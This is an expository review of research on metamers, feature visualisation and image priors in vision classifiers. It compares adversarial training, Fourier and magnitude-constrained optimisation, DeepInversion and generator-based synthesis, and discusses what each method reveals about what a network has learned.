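Adversarial training was the most successful of the changes that Feather and colleagues tried. People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained image networks significantly better than those of ordinary networks with the same design. Training on random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Adding a smoothness constraint to the search on an ordinary network helped, but less than adversarial training did. Other networks also recognised the adversarially trained networks' metamers more often, which suggests that the training had removed some quirks. (A later section explains what this training does to the input gradient.)

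Even so, people still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than real photographs, and having only 16 categories to choose from makes recognition look better than it is. Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't seem to explain why the metamers are recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its final-layer metamers was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

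A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports the same point. One smooths its internal maps before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers from the smoothing version much better. The gain was mostly at the middle layers, with little at the last ones.

### Matching several networks at once

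Matching several networks together should help if quirks of single networks are the problem, because a pattern that one network ignores will often change the activity of another. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search adjusted a noise picture for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps to match the next, and cycled through the group for 40,000 steps. The table describes the metamers matched at a late layer, about 80 per cent of the way through each network.

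| Networks matched together | Appearance | Recognition by other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | Recognisable, with some noise | High |
| Three adversarially trained convolutional networks | Clear, with a faint checkerboard | High |
| Four vision transformers | Unrecognisable | Low |
| Four adversarially trained vision transformers | Clear and natural | Low |

The convolutional groups support the explanation. Recognition of late-layer metamers, averaged over the networks used as judges, was about 42 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the single convolutional network in the study, VGG-19, was not in the group. The search also stopped before the final layers, where people in the earlier study did worst.

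The results for the ordinary transformers are harder to explain by quirks of individual networks. Matching four of these transformers at once could still produce unrecognisable pictures, so either transformers share some unwanted invariances or the search had trouble matching them. Lukas and colleagues tested their pictures on other networks instead of people, relying on the correlation that Feather and colleagues had found. But networks may be an unreliable substitute, since they often misclassified the pictures made with adversarially trained transformers even though those pictures looked like the original photographs.

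A much larger comparison also suggests that the differences between networks are more than individual quirks. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 networks from 15 families of related designs. They fitted each network to predict a person's brain responses to photographs in two visual areas. They then optimised noise until all the networks in a family predicted the same responses to it as to a chosen photograph, and checked whether networks from other families did too.

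The error was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 for other families, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. Some gap is unsurprising, since the search had matched the family's own networks. The differences between families are more informative, because they stayed much the same from one set of photographs to another. In one person's data, for example, metamers from the VGG family worked fairly well on other families, but other families' metamers worked less well on VGG. Some pairs of families also matched better or worse than their general tendencies would predict. The invariances are therefore partly shared between families. However, Ono and colleagues compared predicted brain responses, so their results don't show which pictures people would recognise.

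### Searching for invariances without gradients

A metamer search brings the network's activity for a picture closer to its activity for a photograph. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a picture that scores highly for a class, such as "cup", and searches for another that has nearly the same score but differs as much as possible from the first at a chosen earlier stage of the network.

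The search uses an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the network's responses. It adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, which a trained image generator turns into a picture, instead of changing pixels directly. This limits the search to fairly smooth, natural-looking pictures, so it can't reveal whether a network also accepts fine static. The invariances are also only approximate. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the class score fell by 34 per cent on average when the search made the pixels as different as possible.

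In that network, making the pixels different mainly changed brightness and contrast. Making a middle layer's activity different changed texture and colour, and making a deep layer's activity different changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The researchers then made such pictures from real photographs in 12 categories, and 25 people identified them after seeing each for 50 milliseconds.

People recognised the pictures from the adversarially trained network much better overall, which agrees with the metamer results, but they recognised them less well when the search had changed a deeper stage. For an ordinary ResNet-50, people recognised the pictures from the deep layer best, so the gap between the two networks narrowed there. An ordinary network can therefore tolerate the loss of a recognisable object even when the generator keeps fine static out of the picture.

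The decline with depth may depend on the kind of adversarial training. The network whose pictures people judged had been trained against changes limited in their total size. With a network trained against changes limited at each pixel, recognition stayed high or rose with depth, but this was tested only on other networks, not on people.

The study also qualifies the idea that networks can substitute for human viewers. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks on these pictures correlated very highly with human accuracy for every design tested, but among ordinary networks the correlation was significant for only some designs. Tausani and colleagues point out that their trends with depth differ from those for metamers. They expected this because a metamer stays close to the photograph in the network's activity, while their method pushes the picture as far away as the class score allows.

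### Why a decoder can still recover the photograph

A network's late layers retain more of the original picture than the metamer results might suggest. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recovered much of a photograph from the logits alone, which are the output of the network's last layer. They trained a second network, the generator, to turn the 1,000 logits and some random numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. A third network scored the picture on whether it looked real and fitted the logits. After training, the generator could reconstruct a new photograph in a single pass, without any search.

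The reconstructions usually preserved colours, textures, backgrounds and the kind of object, but they lost the exact positions and number of objects and whether the scene faced left or right. Changing the generator's random numbers while keeping the logits fixed mostly changed the object's pose, size and position. Even reconstructions of photographs that the classifier had mislabelled looked much like the originals.

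This doesn't contradict the metamer result, because the generator was trained on many real photographs and the metamer search wasn't trained on any. Suppose that pictures have only two pixels, that the second is always twice as bright as the first in real photographs, and that a network's late layer responds only to the first. A generator trained on real photographs can recover both pixels from the layer's output. A search from noise will match the first pixel but leave the second at its random starting value. The layer's output is enough to identify the picture only if the picture is known to be a real photograph.

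In the same way, few natural images may produce a given set of logits, while a vast number of unnatural ones do. The generator produces one of the natural images, whereas nothing in the metamer search favours them. Teterwak and colleagues also note that matching internal activity without an image prior doesn't produce natural-looking pictures.

It follows that some of what we see in a reconstruction comes from the generator. Four people compared reconstructions made from the same logits for 64 photographs, and judged the new generator's closer to the original than an older one's 87.5 per cent of the time. But the generator can't account for everything, because the same people preferred reconstructions from an adversarially trained classifier to those from an ordinary one 76.5 per cent of the time, even though both generators were trained in the same way. The generator doesn't use the classifier's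 input gradient, so their preference suggests that the adversarially trained classifier's logits contain more of what people notice in a picture.

The reconstructions are also not metamers, because they don't have to reproduce the original logits exactly. Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through the classifiers. The label stayed the same for 54 per cent of them with the adversarially trained classifier and for 49.3 per cent with the ordinary one. A person would often still recognise the photograph's object in a reconstruction that the classifier labelled differently. The reverse happens with late-layer metamers, which the classifier labels the same as the original but a person can't recognise.

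## Which constraints make the picture recognisable, and what do they add?

A search from noise starts without the knowledge of real photographs that Teterwak and colleagues' generator had, but researchers can add some of it by constraining the search, without changing the classifier. These constraints, called image priors, range from weak ones that only discourage static to strong ones that allow only pictures another network has learned to generate. A stronger prior usually makes the picture more recognisable, but also makes it harder to tell how much of the picture comes from the classifier.

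### Where the fine patterns come from

Mathematically, a picture is a sum of waves of brightness and colour. Some waves rise and fall once across the picture, while others change from one pixel to the next. A wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the picture. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency usually has about a hundredth of the power. Static has about the same power at all frequencies. Pictures from an unconstrained search also have far more power at high frequencies than natural photographs do.

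*Feature Visualization* attributes much of this to strided convolutions and pooling, two operations that convolutional networks use to shrink a picture. A convolution computes each output from a small window of pixels, and with a stride of 2 the window moves two pixels at a time. If the window is three pixels wide, neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so along each row every second pixel lies in two windows and the others lie in one. In two dimensions, a pixel lies in four, two or one windows, depending on its position. Its gradient sums the contributions from those windows, so the gradient tends to be larger at some positions than at others, in a regular grid unrelated to what the picture shows.

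Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. It passes the gradient back only to the position of that value, and the other positions get zero. A network with several such layers overlays grids of different spacing, and every step of the search adds them to the picture.

The guide presents this as only a partial explanation, and later evidence supports that view. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made ten pictures for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, using a search that already favoured low frequencies. The pictures still had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. A standard vision transformer cuts the picture into separate patches, so every pixel lies in exactly one window and the uneven overlap doesn't arise. The paper reports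 no such excess for VGG, an older convolutional network that does use pooling. Some of the fine patterns must therefore have another source, perhaps the static that training leaves in the weights.

### Penalties and random changes

The L2 penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used limits contrast but treats static and smooth surfaces alike. Total variation distinguishes them, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

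$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ number the rows and columns. Subtracting a multiple of this sum from the score penalises static. Blurring the picture after each step has a similar effect because a blur weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Both methods also weaken the edges of objects, which real photographs contain. A bilateral filter, which averages only pixels of similar colour, preserves edges better.

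A penalty on roughness can still allow changes that affect a network but are nearly invisible to people. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, used gradient steps against CLIP to alter AI-generated paintings. CLIP converts each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The search moved each painting's embedding along the direction in which paintings varied most, with a total-variation penalty to keep the alteration smooth. One painting moved from 0.03 to 0.43 along this direction, although no pixel value changed by more than 0.044 of the brightness range and the painting looked almost the same. The search started from finished paintings and capped the size of the change, so it doesn't show what the same method would produce from noise.

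Random transformations take a different approach. Before each gradient step, the search shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly, so that the objective becomes the average score over many altered copies:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\, z_c(\tau(x)) \,\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels and the transformations are small shifts. Averaging the score over the shifts then has the same effect as blurring the weights. A checkerboard of single pixels turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so its contributions cancel. An ear 40 pixels wide hardly changes. A deep network does not behave exactly like this, but there too a pattern gains little unless it raises the score in many slightly different positions.

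*Feature Visualization* shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and reports that even small transformations help a great deal. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) applies the same idea when optimising pictures from noise against CLIP, using random distortions, colour changes and added noise. The reasoning is that a picture that matches the word "bird" should still match it after being slightly altered.

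Transformations probably remove accidental patterns better than they remove non-robust features, as they did in the altered photographs that Crawford and colleagues tested.

### Searching among waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* also obtained much better pictures by changing which numbers the search adjusts. Instead of pixel values, it adjusts numbers $z$ that describe the waves:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

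The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves together to make the picture. The symbol $\odot$ means that each wave has its own fixed multiplier in $w$, and the multipliers are larger for low frequencies. If no multiplier is zero, the search can still reach every possible picture, including static, but the multipliers change the path it takes.

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the strength of wave $k$ in the picture. A change in $z_k$ changes that strength by $w_k$ times as much, so the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $w_k g_k$. One plain gradient step with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the wave's strength by $\eta w_k^2 g_k$. If $w_k$ is one divided by the frequency, a wave with 50 cycles grows 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle and the same gradient. The guide used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, which reduces the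 ratio to roughly 50.

The guide leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a prior. They don't change which pictures score highest, but the search may end at a different local peak. Pictures made without the new coordinates kept improving when the search ran for exponentially more steps, which suggests that speed matters. But the new coordinates reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other constraint. The method also uses a little information from photographs, namely how colours vary together in the training set.

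On newer networks, this method fails even with many transformations, according to Fel and colleagues. They therefore fixed the strength of every wave. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the researchers set all the magnitudes $r$ to their averages over ImageNet photographs and let the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

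$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(r\, e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

The method is called MACO, for magnitude constrained optimisation. The magnitudes are the same for every class and describe no particular object. Combined with random phases, they produce something like clouds. Each search took 256 steps and randomly transformed the picture in two ways, by adding noise and by taking crops that covered about a quarter of it on average.

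The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the activity that two sets of pictures produce in a classifier, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. MACO only modestly reduced the FID between generated pictures and photographs compared with the Fourier method, from 250 to 231 for one vision transformer and from 318 to 313 for a ResNet. The gain was much greater when other networks classified the pictures. Six other networks gave the intended label to between 82 and 97 per cent of the MACO pictures made from the ResNet, compared with between 20 and 64 per cent of the Fourier pictures. In a study with 174 people, MACO pictures helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs a network would favour, whereas Fourier pictures gave no significant help.

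Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the fixed magnitudes with random crops. In a test on one vision transformer, removing the crops increased the FID from 208 to 299, and removing the noise as well increased it to 325. The Fourier method without any transformations scored 313, so fixing the magnitudes did not by itself bring the pictures closer to photographs on this measure, although a second measure of realism slightly favoured it. Removing the crops and then the noise also raised the average logit from 5.05 to 8.18 and then to 11.7, so the network gave its highest scores to the least natural pictures.

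### Building the picture at several resolutions

Fort and Whitaker use neither waves nor a trained generator. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, adds up pictures of different resolutions, from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

Each $P_r$ is a colour picture of $r \times r$ pixels, which the method enlarges to full size before adding it. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, so every pixel value ends up between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the $P_r$ at once to bring the picture's CLIP embedding as close as possible to the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

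This works for much the same reason as the Fourier method. If enlarging a layer copies each value into a block of pixels, one value in the 56-by-56 layer controls 16 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those pixels. When all 16 gradients are the same, the layer moves each pixel 16 times as far as the full-resolution layer does. When they alternate between positive and negative, as in a fine checkerboard, they cancel and the value doesn't change. Coarse shapes therefore grow quickly and static grows slowly. But the full-resolution layer can still produce any picture, including a fooling image, so the method only makes such pictures harder to reach. The short search may also help, because it ends before much static can build up.

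The published settings are simple:

- 100 steps of plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2
- random shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, within a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels
- added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2
- 32 altered copies of the picture at each step
- the average gradient from three CLIP vision transformers

A single CLIP model is enough, and networks other than transformers work similarly well. The researchers also steer the search with extra phrases. A search against CLIP tends to write the requested words into the picture, so they lower the picture's match with "Optical Character Recognition". For some pictures they also raise the match with phrases about high-quality computer graphics and lower the match with "multiple exposure". These phrases are a further constraint, chosen by people who know what a good picture looks like.

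Fort and Whitaker's ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compares three pictures. Optimising the pixels directly gives noise-like patterns. Adding the transformations and the three CLIP models gives some structure but no coherent scene. Also adding the resolution layers gives a natural-looking picture. Fort and Whitaker state that neither the layers nor the transformations are enough on their own, but they show no picture made with the layers alone and give no measurements for any variant.

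The method can also start from the embedding of a photograph instead of a text. The embedding has only 512 numbers, compared with the photograph's 150,528, but the search still recovers the main objects, layout and colours. The details vary from run to run. The resolution layers contain no information about the photograph, so what the search recovers must come through CLIP.

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, replace the layers with an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The search changes this network's weights instead of the pixels. Different layers of the network represent different frequencies, and the search adjusts the low-frequency layers before the high-frequency ones, so the picture develops from coarse to fine. Such a representation does not make a picture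 recognisable on its own, since the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2015 also came from formulas that turn coordinates into colours.

The full method uses real photographs in three ways. It starts from a blurred version of the photograph whose caption is most similar to the text. It uses pairs of similar photographs and captions to correct for a systematic difference between CLIP's text and picture embeddings. It also pulls the result toward the embeddings of similar photographs. A plain version omits these aids and starts from random weights. The table compares both versions with earlier methods on 10,000 captions of everyday scenes. The last column gives CLIP's measure of how well the pictures match the captions, where higher is better.

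| What the search adjusts | FID | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with random transformations | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Resolution layers, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Resolution layers, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| Coordinate network, plain version | 92.7 | 46.9 |
| Coordinate network, full method | 72.5 | 38.6 |

The plain version achieves most of the improvement over the resolution layers, so the retrieved photographs can't be the main reason for it. They bring the pictures closer to photographs but lower the match with the caption. The best match in the table comes from the method that adjusts pixels, whose pictures are among the least natural. D'Orazio and colleagues suspect that this method overfits, matching the target embedding with details that don't belong in a real picture. Even their best result is far from those of trained text-to-image generators, which score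 between 12 and 28.

The contribution of the coarse-to-fine schedule is uncertain. In a smaller test, removing it increased the FID from 107 to 185, the largest effect of any single component. But two variants labelled as lacking the schedule and another component scored only 111 and 120. Either the labels are misleading or the schedule matters less than the first comparison suggests.

### Matching the statistics that a network stores

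The priors so far concern the picture itself. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) constrains the activity that the picture produces inside the network. Its method, DeepInversion, uses the batch normalisation layers found in many convolutional networks. During training, each of these layers records the average and spread of the activity in every channel, where a channel is one type of pattern that the layer responds to. These records remain in the finished network.

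The search starts from noise and minimises

$$L(x, y) + R_{\text{prior}}(x) + \alpha \sum_l \left( \lVert \mu_l(x) - \hat{\mu}_l \rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - \hat{\sigma}_l^2 \rVert_2 \right)$$

The first term is the classification loss for the chosen class, and the second contains the L2 and total-variation penalties. In the third, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances at layer $l$ for a whole batch of synthetic pictures, and the symbols with hats are the recorded values. A fooling image can have a high class score even though its activity in the middle layers is unlike that of any photograph. The third term penalises such differences at every layer. It uses only statistics for the whole batch, so a picture doesn't have to match any particular photograph, unlike a model metamer.

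The pictures show recognisable objects in plausible surroundings, such as a balloon among clouds. To test whether they worked only on the network that produced them, the researchers showed pictures made using a ResNet-50 to four other ImageNet networks, which classified between 80.1 and 94.4 per cent of them correctly. Without the third term, the four networks classified between 6.7 and 28.0 per cent correctly, although the ResNet-50 classified every picture correctly in both cases.

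The researchers also trained new networks, called students, using only synthetic pictures. Each student learned to copy the probabilities that the original network, its teacher, gave to the pictures. The table shows how many real CIFAR-10 photographs the students classified correctly. The last search also favours pictures on which the student and the teacher disagree, to make the set more varied.

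| Pictures for training the student | VGG-11 teacher and student (%) | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise, no prior | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| With L2 and total-variation penalties | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| With stored statistics as well | 84.2 | 91.4 |
| With disagreement as well | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Accuracy of the teacher | 92.3 | 95.4 |

The student in the first row scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so it learned almost nothing from unconstrained pictures that it could use on photographs. This doesn't settle the earlier question of whether those pictures contain useful features of the class. Yin and colleagues point out that inputs so unlike photographs disrupt the teacher, whose answers the student has to copy, and Ilyas and colleagues got a much better result from noise optimised to match the activity a photograph produces in a classifier.

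On ImageNet, a student trained for 250 passes through 140,000 synthetic pictures reached 73.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.3 per cent for its teacher. After 90 passes it had reached 68.0 per cent, while a student trained for 90 passes on 215,000 real photographs reached 76.1 per cent. Pictures from BigGAN, a generator trained directly on ImageNet photographs, gave only 64.0 per cent, so realistic pictures are not necessarily the most useful for teaching a classifier.

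The pictures still lack some of the variety of photographs. Their colours and backgrounds are often similar, with plain green for grass and plain blue for the sea. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may have kept only the information needed for classification, or that starting every search from the same kind of noise leads to similar results.

### Searching through a learned generator

The strongest priors are networks that have learned to produce pictures. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. $G$ had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity they produced in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its training rewarded it for matching each photograph's pixels and the activity the photograph produced in CaffeNet,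 and for producing pictures that another network could not distinguish from real ones.

To make a picture of a class, the researchers keep both networks fixed and search for the code $h$ that maximises

$$z_c(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert$$

The gradient runs back from the class score through the classifier to the picture, and from there through the generator to the code. The researchers also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs usually produce, which improved the pictures considerably. The results looked much more realistic than those of earlier methods, but the researchers had tried random settings and kept the ones that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

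A generator trained on ImageNet also worked for a network trained to recognise 205 types of place, so it can do more than reproduce the classes it learned from. But the pictures got worse when the classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's. This may be because the generator's codes suit CaffeNet in particular, or because the gradient deteriorates as it passes through a deeper network.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, describe this and most other searches as versions of a single update:

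$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3\, n$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the change to the picture at each step, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to its pixels, and $n$ is random noise. The term with $\epsilon_1$ moves the picture toward a more probable picture of any kind, and the term with $\epsilon_2$ raises the classifier's confidence in class $c$. By Bayes' rule, these two terms together point toward pictures that are probable given the class. The term with $\epsilon_3$ adds noise so that repeated searches produce different pictures. A search for a fooling image has $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3) = (0, 1, 0)$, since it uses neither a prior nor noise. An L2 penalty gives $(\lambda, 1, 0)$, where the prior is a bell curve around the average picture.

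The first term requires the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which no one can calculate directly for photographs. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures, gives an approximation:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the denoised picture and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. The change that the denoiser makes points toward more probable pictures. When the researchers applied this to pixels, the denoiser modelled photographs poorly and the search explored slowly. They therefore applied it to the generator's code:

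$$\Delta h = \epsilon_1 \left(R_h(h) - h\right) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_h \log p(c \mid G(h)) + \epsilon_3\, n$$

A simple denoiser for codes produced pictures no better than those of the earlier generator method. The pictures became more realistic and more varied when the researchers combined the generator with the network that had supplied its codes and used the pair as the denoiser. Earlier searches for "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, nearly always produced a close-up of one plant against a green background. The new pictures covered more of the variety in real photographs.

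Recent work often uses diffusion models as generators. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), which produces preferred images for biological and artificial networks, guides a fixed Stable Diffusion model with a CLIP embedding. Such a generator can make almost any result look like a photograph.

### Did the network hold the knowledge?

Fort and Whitaker conclude that models like CLIP already contain the knowledge needed to produce natural pictures, but that an ordinary search fails to reach it. D'Orazio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The opposing view is that the prior supplies what people recognise in the picture. *Feature Visualization* warns that with a learned prior it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Fel and colleagues go further, saying that the two are impossible to separate when the prior is a generator.

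The priors differ greatly in what they could add to the picture. The table lists the information each one gets from photographs, not counting what the classifier under study has learned.

| Constraint | What it takes from photographs |
|---|---|
| Penalties, blur and random transformations | General assumptions, such as smoothness |
| Fourier coordinates | Typical strengths of waves, correlations between colours |
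| Resolution layers | General assumptions about coarse and fine structure |
| Fixed magnitudes | The average strength of each wave |
| Stored layer statistics | Averages recorded while the network was training |
| Coordinate network, full method | A blurred photograph and similar examples |
| Learned generator | The parts, textures and arrangements of many objects |

A constraint that is the same for every class can't explain why one picture shows a shark and another a balloon. With fixed magnitudes or resolution layers, that difference has to come from the classifier's gradient, including the shapes of the parts and at least some of their arrangement. The choice of network also affects the pictures, which it wouldn't if the constraint alone made them recognisable. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason. Fel and colleagues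 found that other networks recognised the MACO pictures from a ResNet far more often than those from a vision transformer, although the constraint was the same.

A generator needs much less information from the classifier. If it could produce only perfect photographs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the classifier would only have to pick out one class in 1,000 to get a perfect bus, which takes about ten yes-or-no answers. It could do this by recognising wheels or yellow paint, and the generator would add the windows, the road and the correct number of wheels. A realistic bus therefore wouldn't show that the classifier had learned what a whole bus looks like.

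Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless take their pictures as evidence that classifiers learn overall structure, which contradicts the suggestion in the 2015 study of fooling images. They also report separate evidence that this structure does not come from the generator. But one of their comparisons shows how much the prior matters. With the same classifier, generators that worked from the codes of early layers typically produced repeated fragments, while those that worked from late layers produced coherent objects. They suggest that each number in an early-layer code controls only a small area, so the search has to coordinate all the areas without any information about the whole. Optimising the class score evidently didn't coordinate them. The late-layer generator may have supplied the arrangement itself, or it may only have made it easier for the search to find one that also scores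 highly with the classifier.

DeepInversion falls between these cases. The network does contain the information needed for a recognisable picture, in its stored averages. But a finished network uses these averages only to rescale its activity, so a picture can get a high score without matching them. The results show that the network's file contains a useful summary of its training photographs, but not that a picture must resemble those photographs to get a high class score.

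A failure to find the right picture therefore explains only part of why the results are unrecognisable. The gradient of an ordinary network contains enough information to build recognisable parts, and sometimes whole scenes, once the search suppresses static. But in the MACO experiment, the search without constraints found pictures with more than twice the logit of the natural-looking ones, so the prior has to exclude pictures that the network scores more highly.

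One way to measure the two contributions more directly is to run the same search, with the same prior, against an untrained network. Fort and Whitaker report that the power in their pictures falls with the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs, but they did not run this control. We therefore can't tell whether the spectrum reflects anything that CLIP learned, because the resolution layers might produce the same spectrum with an untrained network. If the prior is a generator, the search might well yield a realistic picture of some arbitrary object even with an untrained network, which would show that the realism comes from the generator.

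An untrained network may also have unusually smooth or weak gradients, so a second control should shuffle the weights of a trained network within each layer. This preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys what the network has learned. To test a generator, researchers could train it without any photographs of buses and then search for "bus" with a classifier that has learned to recognise buses. A correctly assembled bus would be good evidence that the classifier supplied the arrangement of the parts. The experiment with 205 types of place comes close to this, but its generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, which contain many rooms and landscapes in the background.

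In each case, people who don't know the intended class should name what they see, because someone who has read the caption "volcanic eruption" will find a volcano more easily. FID can't replace them, because it relies on another classifier. The most direct control uses no prior. If plain gradient steps against some network turned static into a recognisable object, what people recognise would have to come from that network.

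## Why do adversarially trained networks give recognisable pictures?

Plain gradient steps on an adversarially trained network's input often produce recognisable objects, even without a prior such as a penalty, blur or generator to supply the shapes. But the best-known of these pictures started from a blurry summary of the class, and searches that started from random noise have had mixed results.

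### What the training forbids

Ordinary training lowers the loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make within a fixed limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a short search. For each photograph, it takes a few gradient steps on the pixels, often seven, to raise the loss. If a step takes the total change outside $\Delta$, it moves the change back inside. It then updates the weights using the altered photograph and the correct label.

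Researchers mostly use two kinds of limit. An L2 limit caps the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. A per-pixel limit, known as L∞, caps the change to each pixel value. A common L2 limit for ImageNet is 3, which is about two brightness steps per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.

A network that does well on this objective can't rely on anything that such a change could reverse, which excludes the non-robust features described earlier. A linear classifier shows how this affects the input gradient. Suppose the score is $w \cdot x$ and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The most harmful change of length $\epsilon$ points directly against the weights, and it reduces $y\,w \cdot x$ to

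$$y\,w \cdot x - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert$$

A pattern that never occurs in photographs adds nothing to the first term, but any weight on it increases $\lVert w \rVert$. Adversarial training therefore shrinks that weight toward zero, whereas ordinary training leaves it near its random starting value.

In a deep network, the input gradient near each photograph plays the role of $w$. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) point out in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that ordinary training doesn't control this gradient, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs. The adversarial loss also depends on the gradient, because the attacker uses it to alter the photograph.

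However, the training only covers images very close to photographs. The attacker can move a photograph a distance of at most 3, while static with values spread evenly over the brightness range is at least about 112 from any photograph. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a search that starts from static.

### Realistic pictures from a class score

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made pictures of ImageNet classes with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They took 60 gradient steps toward higher confidence in the class, with no penalty or random transformations, and got varied pictures that they describe as realistic.

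To measure the quality of these pictures, they used the Inception Score, which depends on the answers of a separate classifier called Inception:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the average of Inception's predicted class probabilities over all the pictures. The score is high when Inception is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading generator, and 331.9 for real training photographs. But their Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

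The two measures disagree because only the Fréchet distance compares the pictures with photographs. One perfect fooling image per class, made against Inception itself, would bring the Inception Score to its maximum of 1,000, about three times the score of real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so Inception is likely to be very confident about them. The Fréchet distance favours BigGAN because BigGAN was trained to make pictures that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones.

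The lead over BigGAN in Inception Score is also fragile. The two sets of pictures differed slightly in resolution, which affects the score. BigGAN, for example, scores only 166.5 at 128 by 128 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier scored 7.5, below both BigGAN at 9.2 and an older generator at 8.4.

The network that made the ImageNet pictures classified only 45 per cent of photographs correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report 57.9 per cent for a network with the same listed training settings and 76.1 per cent for an ordinary one. Evidently, a network can confuse many of the 1,000 classes and still have gradients that can be used to produce pictures with recognisable parts of the objects.

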